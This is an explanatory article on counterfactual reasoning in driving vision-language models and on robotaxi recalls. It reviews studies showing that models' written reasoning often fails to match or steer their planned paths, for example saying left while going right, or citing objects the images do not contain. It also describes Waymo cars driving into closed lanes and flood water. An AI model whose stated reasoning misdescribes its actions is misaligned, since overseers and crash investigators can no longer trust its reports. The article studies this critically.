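Some revisions made a reasonable plan worse. In one scene, the car was waiting at a junction because another vehicle had cut in ahead of it. The first plan was to wait 3.1 s and then move off, and the human driver moved off after 4.5 s. According to the check, any acceleration would ignore a red light, so the revised plan was to stay put for the full 6.4 s. In another scene, the check described the left lane as less congested, and the revised plan added a lane change that the human didn't make. In both cases, the reasoning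 would have been sensible if the description of the scene had been right.

### Calculating the alternatives

In *C-CoT*, Tian, Lian and colleagues (2026) calculated the answers used for training. Their model evaluates accelerating, holding speed or slowing down for the first second, then the same three options for the next two seconds, which gives nine combinations, all with the same steering. For each training scene, a program generated the nine movements and calculated the time to collision with surrounding vehicles. In the simplest case, this is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a 12 m gap closing at 6 m/s gives 2 s. The program labelled a movement unsafe if the result was below 3 s.

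A 7-billion-parameter language model then learned to describe the scene, name the most dangerous vehicle, judge the current risk, label the nine options and output a plan. The scenes came from DeepAccident, a collection of simulated junction crashes based on US accident reports. Of the 2,496 examples, 948 included a collision.

These labels are better evidence about alternatives than a language model's guesses, because a program calculated each one from positions and speeds. They are still crude, because time to collision doesn't account for a driver who would brake or swerve in response, and the tree leaves out steering around an obstacle.

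The trained model's paths collided in 3.52% of the test cases, compared with 5.03% for the same language model before training. That difference includes everything the model learned from the dataset. To isolate the what-if step, Tian and colleagues removed parts of the reasoning from the trained model:

| Reasoning before the path | Paths with a collision | Error after 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| None of the first four steps | 4.72% | 2.35 m |
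| All except the nine options | 3.69% | 2.03 m |
| All | 3.52% | 1.98 m |

The test set had roughly 500 examples, a fifth of the data, so the difference between 3.69% and 3.52% is about one path. The what-if step may have helped the model notice danger, since the share of unsafe scenes it recognised rose from 78.0% to 81.9%. But most of the reduction in collisions came from describing the scene and judging the current risk.

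*XMind* calculates alternatives outside the language model. When another vehicle comes dangerously close, a program looks up the most similar case among those it has already tested in simulation. If the best action in that case differs from the language model's first choice, the language model receives the evidence and decides again. The language model is an unmodified GPT-6 Astra, so the check doesn't depend on training it to criticise itself. In simulated highway driving, the system completed 83.3–93.3% of drives without a collision, on average 6.6 percentage points more than a strong baseline, but it still had a collision in one drive out of 15 in the easiest setting.

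### Driving straight on

OmniDrive, published in 2025, is a training set with questions about simulated alternative paths through real street scenes. Models trained on such questions have reported better plans, but Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, suspect that the training mainly makes them turn less. They trained a model with and without OmniDrive's what-if material and counted how often its planned path moved at least half a metre to the side:

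| Scenes | Number | Without what-if training | With what-if training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5,119 | 6.6% | 1.9% |
| Human driver moved left | 697 | 32.1% | 11.2% |
| Human driver moved right | 979 | 9.4% | 1.5% |

Human drivers moved this far sideways in about a third of the scenes. Both models did this far too rarely, and what-if training made the problem worse. As with the planners without cameras, a model that hardly ever turns can still have a low average error on nuScenes. Oh and Lee offer this as a possible explanation for the reported gains but don't show that it accounts for them.

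### True counterfactuals about accidents

Oh and Lee also point out that methods such as Counterfactual VLA use intervention questions, despite the name. To test the effect of counterfactual questions, which are asked after the event, they trained five small models on dashcam videos of accidents and of normal driving.

Each model first states whether there is an accident and whether the ego vehicle is involved, then describes what happened and why. In one version of the training, it next writes a what-if question and an answer, which for an accident might be "What if the pedestrian had obeyed the signal?" and "There would be no collision." The other version skips this step. Finally, the model chooses between stopping, slowing down and keeping its speed.

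The next table gives the share of clips for which each model gave the right answer, without and with the what-if training:

| Model (billions of parameters) | Accident clips | Accident-free clips | Clips that call for stopping | Clips that call for keeping speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 (1) | 47.5 → 60.3% | 64.4 → 50.6% | 20.4 → 26.2% | 78.0 → 67.2% |
| InternVL2 (2) | 38.8 → 54.3% | 74.1 → 66.1% | 17.3 → 26.5% | 83.2 → 78.8% |
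| InternVL2.5 (1) | 53.1 → 56.1% | 65.9 → 63.2% | 20.1 → 27.8% | 74.3 → 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3) | 60.9 → 75.6% | 49.4 → 32.6% | 21.7 → 45.7% | 59.3 → 45.1% |
| VideoLLaMA2 (7) | 47.9 → 72.3% | 53.3 → 28.7% | 16.9 → 30.0% | 69.7 → 53.8% |

All five models became more likely to stop when they should, and less likely to keep their speed when they should. They also reported accidents more often, both in clips that had one and in clips that didn't. The average of the first two columns, where guessing would give 50%, rose clearly only for the larger InternVL2 (from 56% to 60%). The other models got no better at telling dangerous clips from safe ones.

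In a further test on accident-free clips, the Qwen model chose to stop or slow down in 69% of cases, compared with 25% without the what-if training. The gap persisted after reinforcement learning, and the extra reward for correct stops accounted for only part of it. Without that reward, the two Qwen models still differed by 17.7 percentage points in how often they stopped when they should, down from 24.0 with it.

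The what-if text can't have caused all of this, because the models state whether there is an accident before they write the question and answer, and that first statement had already changed. The new training, or the longer instructions that came with it, must have altered how the models respond to the video. Oh and Lee also tested whether words about danger prompt the models to brake, by adding text to the input for accident-free clips. Hazard-related text raised the Qwen model's rate of stopping or slowing from 69% to 72%, but harmless text raised it to 79%.

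### Hiding the cause of the accident

If the models had learned to identify causes, hiding the cause of an accident should change their decision more often than hiding something irrelevant. Oh and Lee took frames from before each collision and masked the object that caused it, an unrelated object or a patch of background. With the what-if training, the Qwen model changed its decision 52% of the time when they masked the cause, 55% when they masked an unrelated object and 52% when they masked background. Without the training, the figure was 46% for all three.

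The larger InternVL2 model was slightly more selective, changing its decision 45% of the time when the cause was hidden and 40% of the time when an unrelated object was hidden, but it had shown a similar difference without the what-if training. People given the same task changed their decisions much more often when the cause was hidden than otherwise.

Masking a patch of background changed half of all decisions, which suggests that the models' answers are unstable. Running the unmasked clips twice would show how often the answers change without any edit. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez did a similar check on PlanT 2.0 by reordering its inputs. If the models' answers also changed about half the time without masking, this random variation could hide a real sensitivity to causes. The masking results are therefore stronger evidence that these models make poor decisions than that what-if training taught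 them nothing about causes.

The rest of the test supports the same conclusion. The right answer for half of the clips was to keep speed, so a program that always gave that answer would be right 50% of the time. The five models' overall accuracy, calculated from their scores for each type of clip, was about 42–53%, with or without the what-if training. Models that perform this poorly may be unable to benefit from any kind of reasoning.

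### Whether the result applies to better models

The training questions were also a weak way to teach counterfactual reasoning. After an accident, the answer is normally that there would have been no collision, while in the instructions' example for normal driving, a car stops suddenly and causes one. A model can learn to state the opposite of what it just reported without inferring anything about the particular case. The questions also tend to be about other people's behaviour. Knowing that there would have been no collision if the pedestrian had obeyed the signal doesn't help the car decide whether to brake for a pedestrian who is ignoring it.

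The language model that generated the questions, answers and decisions made serious mistakes in 14 of 100 clips that people checked. Oh and Lee repeated the test on the other 86 clips and found that, after what-if training, four of the five models again stopped more often when they should. The mistakes therefore probably don't explain the main result.

Counterfactual VLA wasn't in the study, and Oh and Lee say that their findings may not apply to specialised models like it. It starts from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, the model that began stopping so much more often, so size doesn't set it apart. But it learned from vastly more driving, and its plans include turns, lane changes and timing as well as speed, whereas the plans in the study had only three levels of speed. Peng and colleagues also selected scenes where the first plan was wrong in any direction, so the corrections don't all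 favour braking. In one of their examples, the check shortened a needless slowdown on a motorway from 4.5 to 0.3 s, and in another it added acceleration through a clear junction on a green light. These are chosen examples, but they don't fit a simple shift towards caution.

More caution could still be worthwhile, since failing to stop is usually worse than stopping unnecessarily, but the what-if training would make the Qwen model brake unnecessarily far too often. If one moment in a thousand calls for a stop, then over 100,000 moments the training would add about 24 correct stops and roughly 44,000 cases of unnecessary braking, which can cause rear-end collisions. Engineers who want a more cautious model can give missed stops more weight in the loss, which doesn't require the model to write any what-if text.

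## Whether the stated reasoning tracks causes and steers the car

The reasons that a driving model writes down can improve its driving only if they correctly identify something that matters for how the car should drive and the car's path depends on them. A model can meet one condition without the other. It might correctly write "if I keep this speed, I will reach the crossing while the pedestrian is still on it" but plan the path from the images alone, or it might act on a sentence about a parked van that is irrelevant to the situation.

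Better driving doesn't prove that a model's stated reasoning tracks causes or steers the car. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional if it improves the driving and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its decision. They had an annotator compare the explanations that Nvidia's Alpamayo wrote before and after reinforcement learning for 200 scenes. After the training, the model often planned more accurate paths even where its explanation was no better or had got worse.

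### A green light, a pedestrian and a parked car

*CausalDriveBench*, which Narendiran Chembu and colleagues published in September 2026, tests whether models can tell which objects in a scene matter. In their main example, the ego vehicle is nearing an intersection where the light is green. A pedestrian is standing close to the crosswalk, and a car is parked at the right-hand edge of the road. A camera sees all three, but they have different effects on the driving:

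- The green light is active, because the car is proceeding on account of it.
- The pedestrian is dormant. He has no effect on the car now, but he would if he stepped into the crosswalk.
- The parked car is a distractor, with no plausible way of affecting what the ego vehicle is doing.

The formal test for an active object is counterfactual. An object is active if the car's speed, acceleration or heading would now be different had the object been absent for the past two seconds. It is dormant if a single realistic movement of its own within half a second would make it active. Someone standing near the crosswalk and facing away isn't dormant just because he could turn round and walk.

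Nobody can remove a traffic light from a recorded drive and see what the driver would have done, so the answers to counterfactual questions rest on judgment. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted a causal diagram for each street scene from nuScenes. People reviewed every diagram and corrected 46% of them, most often because Claude had listed a distractor as a cause. Chembu and colleagues produced 7,285 questions from 815 of the reviewed scenes. An independent check of 365 questions found three wrong answers in the answer key.

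The questions cover all of Pearl's levels, and the labels are stricter than in most work on driving. A question counts as counterfactual only if answering it requires knowing what the car actually did. The answers also allow for backup causes, which would produce the same outcome even if another cause were removed. Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting behind another car at a red light. If the light had been green, the car in front would have moved off, so the ego vehicle could have driven on. But if the car in front had broken down, the ego vehicle would have been stuck even at a green light.

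### Scores below chance

About five in six questions are yes-or-no, and the rest offer four options, so guessing would score 45.8% (0.833 × 0.5 + 0.167 × 0.25). The best of the 13 models, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, scored 70.6%. The best driving model, ImpromptuVLA, scored 69.3%. Four driving models scored between 24% and 39%, worse than guessing.

A system that knew nothing about causes would score about 46%, so something else must have lowered these four scores. One possible cause is the answer format, because *CausalDriveBench* counts an unreadable answer as wrong. Orion, for example, scored 68.7% on the yes-or-no questions but 0% on multiple choice, and Chembu and colleagues attribute the 0% to unreadable output. Alpamayo-1.5 got only 17% right on questions that falsely named a distractor as the cause of the car's behaviour. On most of them, it must have either agreed with the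 false claim or given an answer the scoring program couldn't read.

Four of the driving models grew out of general-purpose models that were also in the test, which gives some idea of what training for driving does:

| General-purpose model | Score | Driving model built on it | Score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.0% | OpenREAD | 63.8% | −2.3 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 62.9% | RecogDrive | 54.3% | −8.7 |
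| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.0% | UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | −11.2 |
| Cosmos-Reason-2 | 70.6% | Alpamayo-1.5 | 36.9% | −33.7 |

(RecogDrive actually started from a slightly older version of InternVL.) Some of the losses may not reflect lost causal knowledge. Alpamayo-1.5 learned to write one sentence and a path, and it may have become bad at answering quiz questions. Chembu and colleagues suspect the rewards used in reinforcement learning. Alpamayo's training rewards text that agrees with the path, while OpenREAD's rewards correct answers to questions about driving. They offer this as a hypothesis because they compared only three models on this point and retrained none.

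The driving models scored 6.8 points higher on average on questions about active objects than on questions about distractors, while the general-purpose models scored 6.5 points lower. Training for driving seems to make a model more likely to treat any conspicuous object as a cause.

### Explanations in the model's own words

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined 150 explanations that Alpamayo 1.5 wrote while driving in a simulator built from real recordings. They called an explanation reliable if the images supported it, the manoeuvre was safe and the reason justified the manoeuvre. By that standard, 100 were reliable. Of the other 50, 43 cited something the images didn't support, such as a "lead vehicle" that was in the next lane.

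Reliability was high for keeping to a lane (61 of 75) and following another car (40 of 52), but low for lane changes (16 of 42). Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary driving. Still, two thirds is much better than the same model's 37% on *CausalDriveBench*, which supports the suspicion that the quiz format understates the model's ability.

Another way to check an explanation is to remove the object it names. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (October 2026), Gabriel Manalu and colleagues at KAIST erased the named object from the camera images, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. The new explanations stopped citing the erased object in 157 cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for the earlier Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for a model called AutoVLA.

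So the text responds to the images and isn't just stock phrases. But a model that always gave the nearest large object as the reason would pass this test too. The new path also didn't always match the new text. Before the edit to one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the edit, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path hardly changed.

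### Answering well and planning well

*CausalDriveBench* also compares how well models answer questions with how well they plan paths. On ordinary scenes, the two skills were essentially uncorrelated across the 13 models. UniDrive-VLA planned best, with an average error of 0.68 m, but ranked seventh on the questions. InternVL-3.5 ranked fifth on the questions but had an error of 7.71 m.

Thirteen models are too few to rule out a link. With a measured correlation of −0.1, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Comparing models also can't show whether a given model's text influences its path, because a model could follow its text exactly and still plan badly.

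In a more direct test, the model is given a changed premise, for instance that the light is red, and must plan a new path. The 1,000 reference paths for this test, 209 for intervention questions and 791 for counterfactual ones, are all synthetic. A language model generated them with the help of planning tools, and automatic checks removed any that hit something or left the road. A model that stops two metres short of the reference path therefore gets an error of up to two metres, although a human might well have stopped there.

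Most models adapted poorly. Orion kept essentially the same path in 98.7% of cases, RecogDrive in 89.0% and SimLingo in 80.4%. WiseAD did best, changing its path appropriately in 48.7% of cases.

However, the models received the premise only as text, while the camera images still showed a green light. On a real road, a car should usually rely on its cameras over a sentence that contradicts them. An unchanged path may mean that the model can't reason about the premise, or only that it gives images priority.

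### Rewriting the reasoning

The explanation and the path can change together without one steering the other. *Lost in Fog* (2026) degraded the camera images that Alpamayo-R1 received. When the model's explanation changed as a result, its path moved by 21.8 m on average, compared with 4.1 m when the explanation stayed the same. But the degraded images are a confounder, because a model that misreads the scene may write a different explanation and plan a different path even if the path generator never uses the explanation.

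The relevant quantity is P(path | scene, do(text)), the effect of changing the text while the scene stays the same. Manalu and colleagues measured this by stopping each model after it had written its reasoning, replacing the text and letting the model continue to the path. They made five kinds of change:

- They deleted the text.
- They replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length.
- They swapped in a decision from a different scene.
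- They had a language model rewrite the decision, for instance by exchanging left and right.
- They negated the decision with a fixed template, so that stopping for a pedestrian became carrying on because the road was clear.

A model may react to any new wording, even if the meaning is the same. For each scene, Manalu and colleagues therefore measured how far a paraphrase moved the path and subtracted that from how far a reversed decision moved it. If a reversed decision moves the path by 0.8 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 m, the effect of the meaning is 0.5 m.

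They then needed a scale, because half a metre may be a lot for one model and little for another. They chose the distance that the path moves when all the camera images go blank. For Alpamayo-1.5, this was 3.28 m on average, and the rewritten decision moved the path by 0.64 m more than a paraphrase did, which is 19.5% of the blanking effect. The results for the four models on this scale were as follows:

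| Change to the text | Orion | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 7.4% | 25.9% | 6.8% | 0.2% |
| Filler | 8.0% | 17.1% | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| Decision from another scene | 0.9% | 4.3% | 2.2% | 14.5% |
| Rewritten decision | −0.7% | 10.1% | 14.9% | 19.5% |
| Negated decision | 4.4% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 18.3% |

Orion was tested on scenes from nuScenes, and the other three on scenes from an Nvidia dataset. For Orion and AutoVLA, the presence of text mattered more than its content. Removing AutoVLA's reasoning moved its path further than reversing the recommendation in that reasoning did.

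Alpamayo-1.5 showed the reverse pattern. Deleting its text moved the path hardly more than paraphrasing it did, but all three false decisions clearly changed the path. Apparently, the model's own text usually adds little to what the path generator already gets from the images, while text that contradicts the images can change the path.

Alpamayo-R1 responded much less consistently. According to *VLADriveBench* (2026), the developers of version 1.5 used reinforcement learning specifically to make its text and path agree, which may be why the text has more influence in that version. But version 1.5 also had more training data and a stronger language model, which could also explain the difference.

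It is hard to say whether 14–19% is small. If a car travelling at 10 m/s followed a false instruction to stop and braked at 2.5 m/s², then over the 6.4 s that Alpamayo plans ahead, it would be 16 m on average from where it would have been at constant speed. By comparison, 0.64 m is tiny. But if the text changes from a one-metre nudge to the left to a one-metre nudge to the right, even following it perfectly moves the path by no more than 2 m. The average also doesn't show whether the path shifted slightly in every scene or fully followed the new text in a few, or whether it moved in the direction the text specified.

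### Saying left and going right

Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited text with unedited paths. For every scene in which a model's text stated that the car would move left or right, they checked which side of the car's starting line the path ended on. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 nuScenes scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in 71 of 155, and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about as often as expected by chance.

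The figures for Alpamayo look damning, but the measurement has a weakness. It takes the direction in which the car is pointing at the start as the reference, and roads bend. After a distance s on a bend of radius R, a car that simply keeps to its lane is about s²/(2R) to one side of its original line. At 10 m/s, it covers 64 m in 6.4 s. On a bend with a radius of 1 km, which most drivers would barely notice, that puts it

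64²/(2 × 1,000) ≈ 2 m

to the side, more than many swerves around an obstacle. A short swerve can also be over before the path ends, in which case the endpoint contains no trace of it.

Yu and colleagues describe such a case. Alpamayo 1.5's output stated that the car would nudge left because a trash bin was sticking out into the lane. The lane bent to the right, so the car's path ended 6.58 m to the right of the original line, and a test based on the endpoint would record a contradiction. Relative to the centre of the lane, however, the car moved from 0.96 m on the right to 0.54 m on the left, as the output had stated.

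People who could see the lane and the full video judged that 74 of the 100 paths with reliable explanations matched the text. Yu and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to make the same judgment. It wrongly reported a mismatch for 15 of those 74 when it had only the path's raw coordinates, but for only four when it also had each point's distance from the lane centre.

Curvature and slight swerves could therefore explain much of Alpamayo's poor result. They probably don't explain all of it, because people still found a mismatch in 26 of the 100 cases. That sample included many decisions about speed and left out the unreliable explanations, so its 74% match rate isn't a corrected version of 71 in 155. Measuring those 155 paths again from the lane centre would show how much of the result curvature and slight swerves explain.

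AutoVLA's text predicts its path well, but this result needs the same caution. The median endpoints of its "left" and "right" paths were 7 m apart, so many of them were probably real turns, whose direction is easy to tell from an endpoint. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction as input. If the instruction is to turn left, both the text and the path can follow it without the text influencing the path. Editing the decision in AutoVLA's text had little effect on its path, which suggests that this is what happens. Alpamayo-1.5's text does have some influence on its path, though it often seems to describe that path badly.

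### A path that did not move

In a smaller experiment, *CausalDriveBench* found that the stated reasoning had no influence on the car's path. The experiment used a single scene, in which the car accelerates straight through a green light. Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning was replaced with five alternatives, including an emergency stop for a red light, a left turn and a right turn. The path stayed the same each time, even when the images and the car's past motion were also hidden, which left the path generator with little input besides the text.

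That is hard to reconcile with the edits by Manalu and colleagues, which moved the same model's path by about half a metre on average. The single scene may have been one of many in which the text has no effect, or the replacement text may never have reached the path generator. Manalu and colleagues guarded against such a fault by first reinserting each model's own text through the same procedure. They also tested the Alpamayo models on 349 recorded events, so their result deserves more weight.

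A third study supports them. Yu and colleagues report that *VLADriveBench* edited the reasoning of models as they drove in the CARLA simulator, and found that the text influenced Alpamayo 1.5's actions but not Orion's. However, Alpamayo had never trained on CARLA's images and may have relied on the text more than usual because it couldn't interpret them, so *VLADriveBench* treats the size of the effect as an upper limit.

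In some designs, the text can't affect the path. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes models that produce the text and the path from the same visual features, with no connection between the two. Manalu and colleagues left OmniDrive out of their study for this reason. Alpamayo's path generator does receive the text, but it can also plan from the images alone.

### The decoupling hypothesis

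Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, suggested that training usually leads a model to neglect the text. Under their reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis, the model learns to plan from shortcuts such as the car's speed and past positions, and the reasoning is a by-product. They trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter language model on 50,000 driving scenes and scored their three-second plans out of 100:

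| Input | Writes reasoning | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras, motion and route | Yes | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Cameras, motion and route | No | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Motion and route | No | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Cameras | Yes | 54.6 | 79.2 |

Neither writing out the reasoning nor using the cameras made a difference to the scores. When Song and colleagues replaced the decision in the finished text with an incompatible one from another scene, the open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. In another test, they mirrored the car's past sideways movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every case they inspected, the plan switched sides, but the text still gave reasons for the original direction.

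How the training text was written may have encouraged the split. GPT-4.1 saw the path the human driver went on to take and then wrote text to explain it, so the models learned from justifications of decisions already made.

The table also points to a limit of the experiment. In a test where seeing the scene doesn't improve a plan, reasoning about the scene can hardly improve it either. Like the nuScenes planners that did well without images, these models could score highly by extrapolating the car's motion. The models that Manalu and colleagues tested did use their cameras, since blanking the images moved their paths by 2.4 to 3.3 m on average. Scores can also miss an edit's influence, because the edit can shift a path by half a metre without making it noticeably better or worse.

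The hypothesis therefore holds well for the models that Song and colleagues trained, and fairly well for AutoVLA and Orion, where the content of the text had little effect. It is too strong as a general claim about models that reason in words, because false decisions do change Alpamayo-1.5's path.

### Using the text as a warning

Weak coupling makes the text poor evidence in a crash investigation. If the log contains "slow down for the cyclist", the car may have slowed for the cyclist, for the brake lights ahead or because it was already slowing. The investigator would do better to erase the cyclist from the recorded images and see whether the plan changes, as researchers do with policies that produce no text.

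A car can still drive well with weak coupling, because a path generator that takes the images directly as input can respond to the right things even when the accompanying explanation cites the wrong ones. In the pedestrian example, a policy that brakes whenever someone is in the road is safe regardless of its explanation. Strong coupling would carry its own risk, because a car that always acted on its explanations would also act on the one-third that Yu and colleagues found unreliable.

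When a model's text and driving are only weakly coupled, better text can't be relied on to produce better driving. A model that learns to write good answers to "what if I keep going?" will drive no differently if its path generator ignores them. Foutter and colleagues tried to strengthen the connection by training a second model to spot contradictions between the scene, the explanation and the path, and rewarding the driving model for avoiding them. They then edited images to create rare situations, such as a tree lying across the lane. The resulting model responded 1.6 times as much to these changes as a leading alternative did. They point out, though, that a model can write text consistent with its path and still compute the path without using that text.

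A mismatch between text and path can also be a sign that the path is unsafe. Among the 100 reliable explanations that Yu and colleagues examined, 7 of the 26 paths that departed from the text were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that followed it. Checking for mismatches would still miss some unsafe plans, since 5 of the 15 in a separate set did exactly what the text said.

Both *CausalDriveBench* and the study by Manalu and colleagues tested models that anyone can download, not the software in deployed robotaxis. The four models that Manalu and colleagues edited differed so much from one another that a company would have to repeat the tests on its own system before citing its cars' explanations as evidence.

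## Unfamiliar situations on public roads

Outsiders can read about the failures of robotaxis in service, but they can't rewrite a robotaxi's reasoning or erase objects from its camera images. A company that recalls vehicles in the United States has to file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, even if the remedy is only a software update. These reports describe what the cars did and sometimes what they had detected, but rarely explain how the software reached its decision. Telling whether a failure was one of "what if" reasoning therefore usually takes some guesswork.

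### A pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 m. She survived with serious injuries.

The car detected a collision, but its software misclassified it as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to move out of traffic after a minor collision of that kind, which makes sense. But this car had a person underneath it and should have stayed where it was.

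The software had to predict what would happen if the car moved at that moment, which is an intervention question. The answer depended on where the woman was, and the software had lost track of her. A human driver who saw someone land in front of the car, felt a bump and then saw nobody would conclude that the person was underneath. This is abduction, the same kind of reasoning as inferring from a collision that the road was slippery.

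But faulty perception explains the accident just as well. If the software had classified the impact correctly, its existing rules would presumably have kept the car still. A crude rule, such as never moving after contact with a pedestrian, would also have worked. Cruise chose this simpler kind of fix in November 2023, when it recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay put after a similar collision.

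By then California had suspended Cruise's permits to deploy driverless cars and to test them without a human operator, according to a California State Assembly paper. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) did so partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

A Waymo recall in November 2026 involved a similar gap in what the car could see. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Apparently the car didn't stay stopped once it could no longer see the hand signal. A person would assume that the officer was still there and still wanted the car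 to wait. A rule that a hand signal remains in force until the officer gives another would also keep the car waiting, without any model of what police officers do.

### Driving between the cones

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in spring 2026. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars on 18 May drove between cones closing off a lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of incidents, and on 8 June it decided to recall all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver.

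The Phoenix incidents look like failures of perception, since the software did not recognise the closure. The Bay Area incidents are harder to classify because, according to Waymo, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. Not recognising the zone would again be a failure of perception, whereas recognising it and entering anyway to avoid something else would mean the software ranked the risks wrongly.

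Driving software can rank its options wrongly even if every prediction is right. Suppose that staying in the open lane carries a 2% chance of scraping a stopped vehicle, while driving between the cones in the closed lane carries a 0.1% chance of hitting a worker. Software that weights the two harms equally will choose the closed lane, because the risk there is 20 times lower. Software that weights hitting a worker 100 times more heavily will stay in the open lane, where the expected harm is then five times lower. Both versions make the same predictions about what would happen in each lane and differ only in how they score those outcomes.

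A failure of "what if" reasoning would look the same from outside. If the software predicted that the closed lane would be empty, it would drive in, no matter how heavily it penalised hitting a worker. People know why road crews put out cones, so they expect workers and machinery further along even when they can't see any. But a learner driver can obey the rule "never drive between cones" without thinking about workers.

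Waymo's remedy addressed both causes the company had named. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them priority over other hazards and slows the car when it may have entered one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had driven into one. It began resuming freeway service on 25 June.

### More closed lanes after the fix

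*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents involving Waymo cars between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. None involved a collision or injury. Waymo's second closed-lane recall covered 4,488 cars, and as of 30 November Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy.

In one of these incidents, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, patrol cars hold back traffic in all the lanes behind them, for instance so a crew can clear debris ahead. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

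The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety due to recurring incursions" into zones where people were working (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

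To handle the traffic break well, the car would have had to predict what it would reach if it passed the patrol cars. Overtaking a vehicle that is blocking the road may be reasonable if the vehicle has broken down, but not if police are holding traffic back from a hazard. Software could distinguish these cases with a causal model of why police slow traffic, or with a rule about patrol cars with their lights on.

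The repeated incidents don't establish that Waymo had patched particular cases without giving the cars any general understanding of closed roads, though the simulated policy that avoided cones but ignored a roadworks sign had a problem like that. Closures vary greatly in appearance, so a perception system can improve considerably and still miss some. The number of incidents also depends on how far the cars drove on freeways before and after the June update. Without those mileages, we can't tell whether the update made closed-lane incidents rarer.

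### A flooded road

The recall that looks most like a failure of "what if" reasoning concerned standing water. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the car and drove on.

The car therefore had the most important fact and still made the wrong choice. The right choice depended on predicting that the car might lose control if it drove into the water.

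Other explanations are possible even here. The defect affected only faster roads, where a car that stops in its lane risks being hit from behind. The software may have given that risk too much weight. It may also have been unable to estimate the water's depth, since a camera records only the surface and a shallow puddle can look much like a deep flood. Waymo could require its cars to stop for any water of unknown depth, but they would then sometimes stop for shallow puddles.

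Waymo applied its first remedy the same day, using weather controls and changes to the cars' maps to keep them away from fast roads at risk of flooding. This doesn't help to settle the matter. The recall covered 3,791 cars, and Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall in May.

### Fewer injuries than human drivers

Against these failures stands a very good crash record. Waymo's safety data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The human figures are Waymo's estimates of what average drivers would have had over the same distance:

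| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Over the whole distance, that is about 182 injury crashes instead of 1,023. Seven crashes injured a pedestrian, compared with an expected 93.

Waymo counts its own crashes, whoever was at fault, from the reports it must send to NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage estimates from the same counties, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, and raises the human rate to compensate. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. The airbag figures have no such correction and still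 show an 82% reduction, so the assumption doesn't seem to explain the result.

Waymo has an interest in these numbers and has used them in disputes with regulators. But it publishes its list of crashes, so others can repeat the calculation, and its staff have described the method in peer-reviewed papers on earlier, smaller mileage totals. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that over 25 million miles Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers.

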